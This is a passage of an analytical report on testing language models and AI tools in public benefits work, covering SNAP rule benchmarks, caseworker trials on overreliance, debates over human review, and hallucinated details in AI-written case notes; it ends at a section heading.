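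The two sides disagree less than they appear to. De Liban sympathises with governments that want efficiency, but thinks they should either vet the technology properly or use something simpler. Amanda Renteria, who leads Code for America, recommends trying a tool in a few small counties first and watching for a sharp drop in eligibility. This is good advice, especially if the state compares those counties with others that don't have the tool. If a state introduced AI everywhere while tightening its rules, it could not tell which change had caused a drop.

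### Claims and appeals written with AI

Claimants can use language models too, and a person who would once have given up after a refusal can now ask a chatbot to explain the letter and write an appeal. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which public use of AI seems to have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests to government. Nine of them concern benefits and social protection.

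Schmitz and colleagues found the 84 cases by having a language model search for examples across 12 countries, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. They began with 2,288 government services and kept a case only if an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Officials had done so in 58 of the 84 cases.

In 87% of the cases, AI helped people write legally sophisticated text, which they then submitted themselves. Half of the cases involved both more submissions and more complex ones. Some of Germany's social courts, which hear benefits disputes, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

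These cases do not prove that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim they do. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and only 25 cases include figures on volume. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many separate sources are unlikely to be wrong independently. But officials in different countries read similar news about AI, so their explanations may not be very independent.

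*The New Pro Se* (2026) examines complaints by people who represent themselves in American federal civil cases. Among complaints that did not use a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than complaints from before AI. On standard forms, the flagged complaints had a slightly lower density than the older ones. An agency that asks specific questions on a form may therefore avoid some of the extra reading that AI-written submissions create.

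More appeals can be a good thing, since very few Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances of winning in the German courts. But if those chances stay the same, a 55% rise in cases would increase the number of people who get a wrong decision corrected by the same proportion.

Somebody has to read every submission. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 1,550, its backlog grows by 550 every year, and people with strong cases wait behind everyone else. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and think governments can cope, but the fastest remedies make services harder to use. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

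Benefits agencies have fewer of these options. Many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications, redesigning a service can take years, and American states now pay more for each caseworker they hire. AI is the obvious alternative. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, while in 14 they added fees or other obstacles.

If Brazil's certificate detector wrongly flags a genuine medical certificate as fake and officials treat the flag as proof, the sick person will have to prove that the certificate is real.

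## Tests of language models on benefit rules

Michigan has not disclosed how often its case-reading tool is wrong, but researchers elsewhere have tested language models on benefit rules without a caseworker to catch the mistakes. The best 2026 model in the main test of SNAP advice meets about three quarters of the experts' criteria. Most of the other tests used 2024 models that companies have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities, but the kinds of mistakes recorded are still useful to know.

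### Answering questions about SNAP and Medicaid

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Benefits Network, 2025) reports four experiments that a Georgetown University team ran between June 2024 and February 2025. In the first, the team asked GPT-4o, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Gemini 1.5 Flash about SNAP and Medicaid in seven states. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The three models' answers averaged 82% to 86% for being current and correct for the state, but only 56% to 60% for completeness.

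These percentages are inflated because the team divided each score by 5, so even the worst possible answer gets 20%. A completeness score of 58% means an average of 2.9 out of 5, just below the middle of the scale. The models' answers scored lowest for being up to date (76%) when a question gave somebody's income and asked whether they qualified, and that question often decides a case.

In the second experiment, the team used retrieval-augmented generation to give GPT-4o access to the states' policy manuals, some more than 1,000 pages long. In this method, software splits a document into passages, finds the ones most similar to the question and passes them to the model. Across 228 answers, average accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% for SNAP, depending on the state, and from 86% to 100% for Medicaid. Completeness was much lower, at 35% to 63% for SNAP and 45% to 59% for Medicaid.

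When the team asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed being aged 53 to 59, being fit for employment and volunteering for the state's work programme. A 30-year-old parent who believed this answer would not apply for SNAP. The model had apparently been given a retrieved passage about work rules and presented it as the whole eligibility policy.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits. They used GPT-4 to draft 770 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, based on errors that quality control reviewers had found in real cases. Former SNAP auditors revised the questions, and at least two of them verified each answer.

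Nava's chatbot got 85% right on the 89 multiple-choice questions in the researchers' experiment. Without answers to choose from, it got 76% right on the same questions, or about eight more wrong. The second score is closer to real use, since clients don't supply a list of possible answers. Even the open questions may be easier than casework, because the correct answer depends on a particular combination of the client's characteristics in only 25 of the 770 questions.

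### Results for 2026 models

The main test of current models is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). It has 459 questions of the kind SNAP clients ask. Each question has an average of seven criteria for a good answer, which SNAP experts validated. The published scores use 230 of the questions. The model under test can search the web and exchange messages with a second model playing the client, and a third model marks its answers. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first with 76.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 74.9%.

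A later version of a model did not always score higher. GPT-6 Sol got 56.6%, about 10 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 70.6%. An agency that switches to a newer model therefore needs to repeat its tests.

The score is the share of criteria met, not the share of answers that are right. An answer can miss a criterion by leaving out a useful warning, so Vals AI went too far in June, when the top score was 71.7%, in writing that people would get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time.

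In a published sample conversation, the client asks how long leftover benefits stay on the card of someone in Missouri who no longer qualifies. The experts wanted the answer to include that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, even if the person is still using the card. The model explained the two methods that federal rules allow but could not confirm which one Missouri uses, because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. The answer is incomplete, but its advice to spend each deposit within nine months is safe to follow.

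The marking is also imperfect. When Vals AI compared the marking model with SNAP experts, the model agreed with the experts on 80.6% of the criteria. It was harsher on 15 and more lenient on 7, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

Models improved most when they could ask the client questions. Their average score rose from 28% when they had to answer at once to 53% when they could ask follow-up questions. Web search alone added less than 5 points. In the first version of the test, however, follow-up questions added only about 7 points, so the gain depends a lot on how the test is built.

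*Public Benefits Bench* tests advice to clients, which is easier to correct than a decision on a claim. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) is closer to an eligibility determination because it has models work out benefits and taxes for 100 households, with and without a rules calculator. No published scores are known for 2026 models on the Georgetown team's rule extraction and coding tasks, or on the interactive eligibility test described below.

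### Turning policy into rules and code

An agency could also use a language model to help write a rules engine, which would then decide individual cases. The Georgetown team's other two experiments tested parts of the writing task.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules, such as the income limit for each household size, for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got every income and asset limit wrong. It got nearly all of the citizenship and work rules right, probably because these are much the same in every state. When the team supplied the states' policy documents, GPT-4o filled in almost everything correctly.

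One of the remaining errors concerned how long a household in Georgia can receive SNAP before it must prove its eligibility again. The documents the team had collected lacked the relevant passage, and GPT-4o supplied a wrong value. An empty field would have been better, because staff would have noticed it. People also had to write the template first, because without one the results changed with small differences in the wording of the request.

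The fourth experiment asked GPT-4o for a Python program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The team gave it the correct extract from the policy manual and tried three approaches:

- With a short instruction, the program gave wrong results and sometimes crashed. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it relied on their school status but never asked for it.
- With detailed instructions in eight steps, the program was partly correct. This was the best result.
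- With the work split into stages (a summary of the policy, then an outline of the program, then the code), the program did not run.

The staged approach failed because each stage lost details that the next one needed. The summary included the rule that people aged 51 to 59 must register but omitted the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six, an error that would impose a work rule on sick people. The outline then exempted every carer, whoever they cared for, which would excuse people who should register.

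This small test covered one rule in one state, and the team had no expert-written test cases for checking the programs. Newer models write much better code, so the crashes matter little now. The missing exemptions matter more, because a program can run without crashing and still apply the law incorrectly.

### Finding out the facts

Agencies seldom have all the facts on file, so an agent that decides claims also needs to know what to ask. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called BeNYfits. It uses plain-English rules for 82 benefits and services in New York City, from tax credits to a subsidy for air conditioners. One language model plays a member of an invented household, and the agent under test questions it about several benefits at once. Many of the rules overlap (53 of the 82 depend on age),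 so a good agent asks for a fact once and uses it for every programme that depends on it.

Toles and colleagues scored the agents with a measure called F1. It combines recall, the share of eligible cases the agent approves, with precision, the share of its approvals that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning before each step, slightly below the 36.3 scored by flipping a coin for every decision. The models that worked without code often ended their questions before collecting the facts they needed. They also repeated questions, mixed up household members and limited their questions to the person they were talking to, even when another member might qualify.

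To fix this, Toles and colleagues built an agent called ProADA that uses program synthesis, which means having a model write a program. It works as follows:

1. Before the conversation starts, GPT-4o reads the rules for each benefit and writes a Python function that decides eligibility from a list of facts.
2. The agent runs the function with an empty list. The function stops at the first fact it needs and cannot find, such as whether the person is a homeless or runaway youth.
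3. A language model turns the missing fact into a question and puts it to the user.
4. The model converts the user's reply into a value the function accepts, such as "yes" or a number, and adds it to the list.
5. The agent runs the function again and repeats the process until it has a result for every benefit.

With GPT-4o writing both the code and the questions, ProADA scored 55.6, compared with 42.2 for the best agent that worked without code. It averaged 16.5 exchanges with the user per conversation, about the same as GPT-4o on its own. One of the researchers did much better when playing the agent for 39 decisions, getting 89.7% right, compared with ProADA's 63.3% on the full set those decisions came from.

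### Why writing the rules as code is different

When a model judges each case directly, it has to interpret the rules every time, keep track of the facts and decide when it has enough of them. It can make a different mistake in each case, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. With ProADA, the model interprets the rules once, before it handles any cases. The resulting function then decides every case, as a rules engine would.

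This makes the system much easier to check, because a lawyer and a programmer can read the function and test it on invented cases with known answers before anyone uses it. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme take a similar approach to tax in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, combining a language model with a separate program that calculates what a person owes.

A mistake in the code is repeated across many cases, as in Robodebt and MiDAS, so consistency is an advantage only if someone has checked the rule. The language model can also misread what the claimant says. If a claimant mentions irregular work and the model records that they have no job, the code will apply the rule correctly to a wrong fact and produce a wrong result.

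ProADA also could not recover when a user replied "I don't know", although real claimants often don't know exactly what they earned or when a job ended. A human interviewer would ask for a payslip or come back to the question later.

BeNYfits probably overstates how well code would work in a real agency. Toles and colleagues worked from short summaries of the rules, removed ambiguous wording and wrote their own programs to determine the correct answers, so a program can settle every case in the test. For a rule that depends on judgement, such as whether someone had a good enough reason to leave a job, a person or a model would still have to make the judgement and enter the result into the program.

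### Records that need professional judgement

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on this kind of judgement using child welfare records. The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. Child welfare is different from benefits work, but the files have similar problems because they are long and people's circumstances change.

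The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on local computers, so the records can stay private. Each family had a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control their anger. The model classified each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases by whether it showed any work towards those goals. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

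The model's labels matched the human labels on 80% of notes in cases that lasted up to 145 days, but on 73% in cases that lasted 233 to 387 days. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 in the shorter cases and 0.40 in the longer ones. The model marked 27% of irrelevant notes as relevant in the shorter cases and 47% in the longer ones.

In the longest cases, new problems often made the plan outdated. A plan might aim to improve a parent's relationship with a child, and then the parent is placed under house arrest and cannot visit. Later notes deal with the new problem, but the model tended to count such notes as work on the original goals.

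Some notes were hard even for people to classify. One plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator, but their caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Managers might say this was outside the plan, while frontline staff might see it as part of helping the family. Moon and colleagues conclude that models can help staff search and sort notes, but that theirs missed changes in a case that take social work training to recognise, and those are the changes staff would have wanted help with.

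A larger and newer model would probably avoid some of the errors. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model often could not identify who had done what, and it could not interpret the local abbreviations. But a better model can't fully solve the mediator problem, because experienced staff could reasonably disagree about the right answer.

### What an average score hides

Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 claims and get 90% right. The first makes 1,000 errors at random, and half of them are overpayments. The second wrongly refuses all 1,000 self-employed claimants and gets everyone else right. Their accuracy is the same, but the second is far worse for self-employed claimants.

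The difference grows when people claim again. If the first system's errors are independent, it has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, chance of getting the same person wrong three times in a row, so this would happen to about 10 people. The second system would refuse the same 1,000 people every time.

The direction of the errors can be worked out for BeNYfits. One of its two sets of cases contains 305 decisions, selected to cover as many different routes to approval or refusal as possible. The published rates for ProADA with GPT-4o imply these numbers:

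| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 57 | 89 |
| Not eligible | 23 | 136 |

ProADA was right in 63% of these decisions, but it denied 61% of the eligible cases. It made nearly four times as many wrongful denials as wrongful approvals.

Accuracy is even less informative when few people qualify. In the second set, which Toles and colleagues designed to resemble New York's population, 15.5% of the cases were eligible, so a system that refused everyone would have got 84.5% right. ProADA got 86.8% right but refused a third of the eligible cases.

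An average can also hide differences between runs. Toles and colleagues ran ProADA three times on the second set with Llama 3.1 70B asking the questions, and it approved 72%, 61% and 39% of the eligible cases. Some of this variation may come from the model playing the claimants, whose answers could also change between runs. But a real claimant could not know that another attempt might produce a different result.

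Some mistakes repeat across models. Vals AI found that strong and weak models had difficulty at much the same stages of the SNAP process, though the weaker ones did worse. This makes the weak points easier to predict, but it also means an agency can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

Errors also tend to affect people with complicated lives. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot that tested small, older models on 30 SNAP questions. GPT-4.1 Mini, one of these models, averaged about 40% when answering from memory. The models generally did well on basic income limits but struggled with recent changes in the law, differences between states, and families whose members have different immigration statuses. They would score well on a test made up mostly of simple questions even if they handled such families' cases badly.

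In Vals AI's test, models averaged about 41% on fraud and on denials, 52% on immigration status and 55% on income. But the test included only six questions on fraud and three on denials, the subjects where errors did the most damage in Michigan and the Netherlands. An agency would need to check around 140 cases from one group of claimants to measure a 10% error rate for that group to within about 5 percentage points.

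## Experiments on caseworkers who get AI suggestions

Michigan says its staff still make every decision on the SNAP cases its AI tool reads. How much this protects claimants depends on what caseworkers do when the software is wrong, and testing the model alone can't show that. Researchers have run two randomised trials with people who handle benefits cases, one on SNAP advice in Los Angeles and one on unemployment claims in Colorado.

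### The SNAP chatbot experiment

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for SNAP and other programmes. These caseworkers advise clients but don't decide claims, and they had four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and randomly assigned 31 to work alone and the other 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

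The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance from answers by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. SNAP experts helped them pick the most helpful right answer to each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers could then set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. Nava's real chatbot, at 85%, falls within this range. Because the researchers controlled the accuracy, the results should remain useful as models improve.

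| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Random guessing would score 20% to 25%. Even poor chatbots raised caseworkers' scores a little, and the best raised them by 27 percentage points. But the top group of chatbots added only 3 points more than the middle group, and with so few caseworkers that difference could be due to chance. Caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

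### Overreliance and underreliance

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions on the same questions.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 73% |

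A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy, to below the level expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where many caseworkers must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Accepting a system's wrong output is called overreliance.

The exact size of that fall is uncertain. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the unaided group had done well on them. Some of that success was probably luck, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

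These figures also show how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. If it is right on a share *p* of the easy questions, it breaks even when:

0.854*p* + 0.297(1 − *p*) = 0.75

This gives *p* ≈ 0.81. The same calculation gives about 0.17 for the hard questions, because caseworkers on their own did no better than guessing on them. A chatbot that was right 75% of the time would therefore help caseworkers on hard questions and hurt them on easy ones. An agency that looked only at the average score could miss the harm on easy questions.

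The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and they did not agree noticeably more often with better chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Those who believed the chatbot was accurate did better, but this doesn't mean they had good judgement, because even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so following it more often tended to raise their scores.

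Caseworkers also underrelied on the chatbot, rejecting many correct suggestions. On the hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always correct scored 65%, when copying every suggestion would have scored 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it will be the larger problem as chatbots improve. They are right about the average score, because an accurate chatbot gives few wrong suggestions to follow. But those few can still harm a client if a caseworker who knew the answer changes it to match the chatbot's.

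Caseworkers can follow the chatbot's wrong answers or reject its right ones, and it is difficult to reduce one error without increasing the other. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, for example, may lead caseworkers to reject more right answers. Exact quotations from the policy manual are more promising because a caseworker can check them. Nava's real chatbot provides these quotations, but the suggestions in the experiment did not include them, so the experiment may overstate how often a caseworker with time to check would follow a wrong answer.

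### What reviewers would catch in 10,000 cases

Suppose a language model agent makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and a person reviews all 10,000. If reviewers reached the right answer in 18.5% of the wrong cases, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, they would correct about 93 errors and miss about 407.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. The caseworkers answered 27% of the 35 questions wrongly even when the suggestion was right. At that rate, reviewers would turn about 2,570 of the 9,500 right decisions into wrong ones, and errors would rise from 500 to nearly 3,000.

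A real agency should expect better results than these. The 35 questions were mostly hard, and the researchers had chosen incorrect suggestions that seemed plausible. The caseworkers were relying on memory, only 4% said they were very familiar with the material, and over a third failed an attention check. An agency's own eligibility workers have more training on SNAP, and they can open the file and look up the rule.

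Other differences could make real review worse. A reviewer with a backlog may have less time than a volunteer taking a test. Errors are also rarer in the example than they were for many of the caseworkers, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 good decisions may read the next one less carefully. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on how to design such trials, distinguishes experiments in real deployments from those in contrived settings. The Los Angeles experiment was the second kind, so 18.5% is not an estimate of how many errors an agency's reviewers would catch.

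The arithmetic is still useful for working out how good reviewers would have to be. In the example there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so reviewers reduce the number of errors only if the share of right decisions they change to wrong ones is less than a nineteenth of the share of wrong decisions they correct. If they correct 18.5% of the wrong decisions, they must spoil fewer than 1% of the right ones, and even if they correct 80%, the limit is only about 4%.

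This limit becomes stricter as the software improves. If only 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, reviewers who fixed 80% of them could wrongly change no more than 0.8% of the correct ones without lowering overall accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency might reasonably accept some extra overpayments if its reviewers prevented enough wrongful denials.

### Checking AI flags before payment

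Michigan's staff check possible errors that software has flagged, which is a different task from reviewing a finished decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this kind of review using federal records of SNAP errors. In one version, staff check the cases with the highest risk scores. In the other, they also get AI flags for specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Under the main assumptions, review costs about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with both.

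The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Chohlas-Wood varied these rates, which nobody had measured, and found that the cost advantage held across a wide range, but calls the effectiveness of generative AI at finding SNAP payment errors "largely unproven". The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

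The assumption about reviewers looks less optimistic when compared with the relevant Los Angeles results. Confirming a real flag means accepting a correct suggestion, which the caseworkers did 73% of the time on the 35 questions. The 18.5% figure is relevant to false flags, where the reviewer has to recognise that the software is wrong.

Reviewers who trust a tool too much can still improve a system's accuracy if most of the tool's flags are right. Suppose the tool raises 1,000 flags, of which 800 mark real errors. Reviewers who accept 80% of those 800 correct 640 errors. If they also accept 80% of the 200 false flags, they introduce 160 new errors, leaving 480 fewer errors overall.

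If only 200 of the 1,000 flags were correct, the same reviewers would correct 160 errors and introduce 640. Because fraud is rare, most fraud flags are likely to be false. Without Michigan's figures on false flags, outsiders can't tell which of these examples is closer to its tool. Accepting a false flag may also lead to a wrongful denial, which the payment error rate doesn't count.

### The Colorado trial

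The Colorado trial tested the two language models that suggest topics and draft questions for an adjudicator's fact-finding. Magesh and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that is now more than two years old. The claims data could not leave the state's secure systems, so the researchers needed a model that could run there. They trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples from claims handled by some of the state's most experienced adjudicators.

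Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from workers who had quit their jobs. The agency chose the adjudicators partly by who was interested and available, so they may have been more skilled than their colleagues. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without it.

Each adjudicator in the trial handled 10 claims a week, alternating between a week with the tool and a week without it. This crossover design let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which matters when adjudicators differ a lot. But an adjudicator who learns a good question from the tool may ask it again the next week without the tool, which would make the measured benefit smaller.

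The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one from each pair that they would rather send.

All eight adjudicators said the tool was useful and that they would use it at least sometimes. But only half thought it saved time, and it cut drafting time by an average of 4 seconds, which could easily be chance. It sped up some of the quickest cases, but on complicated claims adjudicators spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it. The questionnaires grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. The reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

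The model's drafts looked much better in the comparison with old case files. Reviewers preferred the unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the agency's questionnaires in 31%. This result is only suggestive, because it rests on 90 comparisons. Reviewers also preferred what adjudicators wrote without AI in the trial to the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%.

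An agency that had compared the tool only with its old files would probably have credited the AI with most of this improvement, though nearly all of it may have come from the conditions of the trial. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, had more time than usual, or taken more care because researchers were watching. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions and would probably improve quality in practice, especially when an agency has to hire many new staff. This conclusion is somewhat generous, because their reviewers preferred drafts by unaided adjudicators to drafts by the model alone, and the trial included no newly hired staff.

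### Differences between adjudicators

Some evidence suggests that the tool helped weaker adjudicators. Two participants, whose unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. With the tool, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and the gap in draft quality disappeared. Reviewers also strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones.

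If this holds more widely, such a tool would reduce the "benefits roulette" in unemployment claims. But the finding comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by what they said after using the tool. A larger trial would need to identify the less skilled adjudicators beforehand.

Adjudicators who all rely on the same list of topics may make more similar decisions without making better ones. If the list omits an important topic, they may all miss it. The trial could not detect this kind of correlated error because it measured the quality of the questions, not whether claimants received the right decision.

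Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of overreliance or underreliance. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. They usually edited it, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the originals.

This is good evidence that the adjudicators were paying attention, but it doesn't contradict the Los Angeles results, because a questionnaire can be written in many acceptable ways and a question about eligibility usually has one right answer. The Colorado researchers also didn't plant errors in the drafts to test whether adjudicators would notice them. An adjudicator can improve the wording of five questions and still miss that the draft has no question about an unsafe workplace.

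A newer model would probably write drafts that need less editing. The time saved is uncertain, because the adjudicator would still have to read the claim to judge the questions.

### Older experiments and field studies

In two experiments on overreliance in the public sector, run before chatbots became common, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This suggests that some of what people call automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, is a general tendency to defer to advice.

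In the second of these experiments, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made little difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. If caseworkers behave the same way, human review would be least effective for groups that already face suspicion, such as the immigrant parents in the Dutch scandal. In the Los Angeles experiment, changing a client's age or gender did not affect caseworkers' accuracy, but the experiment did not vary ethnicity.

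The best field evidence for human review comes from child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate some of the highest-scoring reports.

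After the county introduced the model, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros where there should have been records, so workers saw some wrong scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

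Because these were real decisions about real families, the result is more relevant to agencies than a test on invented questions. But the county did not introduce the faults at random, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The result also shows only that workers followed wrong scores less often, not that they caught most of them.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a newer field study from Switzerland. Between 2020 and 2023, placement officers entered refugees' cases into a tool that randomly assigned them to AI-based matching or a control group, and the researchers analysed 2,000 cases. The trial tracked what happened to the refugees for three years, while neither the Los Angeles nor the Colorado trial measured what happened to claimants. However, it did not involve language models or benefits, and it doesn't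 show how well officials catch a system's errors.

### The dispute over human review

Many governments treat human review as the main protection against bad software, and some write it into law. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human review. Green argues that most research shows people can't do the reviewing these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe.

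Agencies often buy software because it is more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Letting staff overrule the software doesn't solve this problem, because people often overrule it in the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, have frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing. In some experiments, adding explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

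The Los Angeles results support much of Green's argument, because the caseworkers followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. Green wrote before agencies began using language models, so the similarity suggests that the problem is not limited to risk scores.

The Allegheny study is the strongest contrary evidence, and Green acknowledges it as an exception. The hotline workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the results, although no experiment has tested it directly. The explanation also fits the Dutch case, where officials could not see the reasons behind a risk score.

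A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary of a case is in a position closer to that of the Los Angeles caseworkers, because they cannot see facts the agent left out. Human review is more likely to work if the reviewer reads the original documents, but reading them uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less of it among people at the United States Military Academy than among the general public. The two groups probably differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison doesn't show how much a course would improve caseworkers' judgement. The study also found that reducing overreliance does not automatically reduce underreliance. Green accepts that training can lessen automation bias but cites research showing that training can't eliminate it.

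Reviewers could also write down a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. This step could have helped with the easy questions in Los Angeles, which most caseworkers could answer correctly on their own. It would help less with hard questions, where the preliminary answer would often be a guess.

Green's other objection is that human review can shift the blame for a bad system from the managers who bought it to the junior staff who use it. This would apply even if reviewers were fairly good. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. Changing the description in this way lets an agency blame its staff when the software fails while still taking credit for its successes.

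Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that a decision is suitable for software and, if it relies on human review, that the reviewers can catch errors. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green doesn't want agencies to let the software run alone. Decisions that need little discretion could be mostly automated if the software had passed rigorous tests, but people would decide alone where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the software is unreliable.

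By this standard, software could calculate whether a household's income is below the SNAP limit, but MiDAS could not have decided whether someone had committed fraud.

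## Failures that language model agents add

A caseworker who checks a language model agent's work has to look for mistakes that Robodebt and MiDAS could not make. Those systems applied fixed rules to dates, amounts and coded answers. An agent also reads and writes ordinary text, so it can add information that nobody supplied to a case file, or give a convincing explanation that had little to do with how it reached its result. Most of the evidence comes from social work, medicine and programming. It shows that these failures happen, but not how common they would be in benefits casework.

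### Invented facts

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far, so it can produce sentences that are likely but false. If an interviewer's notes leave a gap, the model may fill it with whatever such notes usually contain, which researchers call hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, reports that newer models tend to add plausible details rather than obvious fabrications, which makes the mistakes harder to spot.

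The evidence closest to benefits casework comes from British social workers, who use AI tools to transcribe and summarise conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found such tools in use at 85 local authorities, according to the Christian charity CARE (2026). In some cases, false warnings of suicidal thoughts had entered people's official records.

According to Newcastle City Council, the tool drafts a summary, staff review and edit it, and they then copy it into the case management system as the official note, which informs later assessments. Staff should catch any invented details during the review, but CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation, reports the institute's finding that some staff spend an hour checking while others skim the text in minutes.

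Medicine offers an error rate. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical text and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. If that rate applied to a 40-sentence case note and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invention would be:

1 − 0.9853⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

The true share of affected notes would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult notes, and newer models may invent less. But even a low error rate per sentence can affect many files.

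A benefits claimant might tell an interviewer that she left her job after her shifts changed. The agent's summary adds that she gave two weeks' notice, which she never said but which is common when people resign. An adjudicator who reads this may conclude that she left calmly and by choice.

Robodebt also put false facts in files, by assigning earnings to fortnights when people had not worked. But anyone with the annual total could divide it by 26 and trace the false figure. The false statement about two weeks' notice can't be traced to a source like this.

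### The same facts in different words

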